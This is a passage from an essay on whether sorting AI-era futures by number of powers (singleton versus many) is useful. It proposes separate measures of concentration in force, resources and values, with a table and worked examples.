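It may also explain why the two categories are so uneven. "One" describes a fairly specific arrangement, while "many" covers everything else, from two nuclear-armed states to trillions of AIs. Those worlds need different theories, so a scheme that starts with the number of powers almost immediately has to subdivide "many".

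### What a single power makes possible

The best defence of the axis is Bostrom's point that every singleton can solve global coordination problems. The invented numbers about alignment do not refute this point, because it is about which futures are reachable. For example, a singleton could choose to delay settling space, while rivals could do that only if every one of them agreed and kept its word. We might learn a lot from knowing that a singleton had more options, even if we could not predict which one it would take.

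But making the number of powers the main division requires something closer to the claim that only singletons can solve these problems. If several states can solve them through a treaty, as Assadi thinks is possible in principle, then we can't use the number of powers to tell which futures are reachable. A defender could reply that states with such a good treaty would count as one agency in Bostrom's broad sense. That saves the claim by changing how we count powers. The first question would then be whether the world can solve its coordination problems, and "one power" would mean any world that can.

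A defender could also reply that treaties without a supreme enforcer will eventually fail, so in practice only a singleton has the ability. This reply is stronger because it makes a claim about the world that could be false. The claim depends on whether AIs can verify promises and whether defence is strong enough for states to survive an occasional betrayal. Even Assadi's flowchart starts with the question of world government, though a "no" leads to two more chances instead of straight to an evolutionary future.

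### Force, resources and values

We could also measure how concentrated power is in a world, instead of treating polarity as a choice between two categories. A single scale would still leave out a lot, because a world can be centralised in one respect and divided in others.

| World | Force | Resources | Values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 1990s | Several nuclear powers | Many owners, one much richer state | Many |
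| Matolcsi's monopoly of force, with sovereign countries under it | One | Many owners | Many |
| One company owns nearly all AI, but states keep their armies | Several | Highly concentrated | Many |
| Two armed superpowers that have come to want the same things | Two | Two large blocs | Nearly one |

Resources are the easiest to measure. Economists often measure a market's concentration by squaring each firm's share and adding the squares. Dividing 1 by that total gives an effective number of firms, and the same method works for powers. Four powers with 25 per cent of the world's resources each have an effective number of 4. If one has 70 per cent and the others have 10 per cent each, the effective number is 1/(0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 1.9, so the second world is much closer to having a single power even though it also has four.

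Military influence isn't proportional to economic size. Assadi points out that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery it could fire at Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence. For force, the important number is how many powers nobody else can safely disarm, and it can change suddenly. If one state learned to stop every missile, that number might fall from nine to one while everybody's share of the world economy stayed the same. Asking whether there is one power or many is therefore still worthwhile for force, because a smooth scale could hide the moment when a singleton becomes possible.

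We could measure how far the powers' values differ by how much each would lose if another got its way. Suppose A values its own ideal future at 100 and B's at 95. Even certain victory in a war would gain A only 5, so a war that destroyed 10 units of value for A would not be worth fighting, even if nobody could enforce the peace. If A valued B's ideal future at 5, victory would gain it 95, and the two would need strong deterrence or a very reliable treaty to avoid war. Two worlds with the same number of powers could therefore face very different risks of war.

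Values could become more alike without any change in who controls the use of force. Assadi suggests three ways this might happen, though he treats none of them as certain. Many political disagreements may really be about facts, so better social science could reduce them. If there are objective moral truths, people might come to agree on them as they have on much of physics. Even if there are none, different people might reach similar conclusions after enough careful thought.

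Wealth might reduce conflict as well. Richer neighbours are more tempting to rob, but people who are already rich care less about getting richer. Assadi cites research by Ben Garfinkel finding that the second effect is stronger. That effect depends on human psychology today, however, and AIs or altered humans might want a second galaxy as much as the first.
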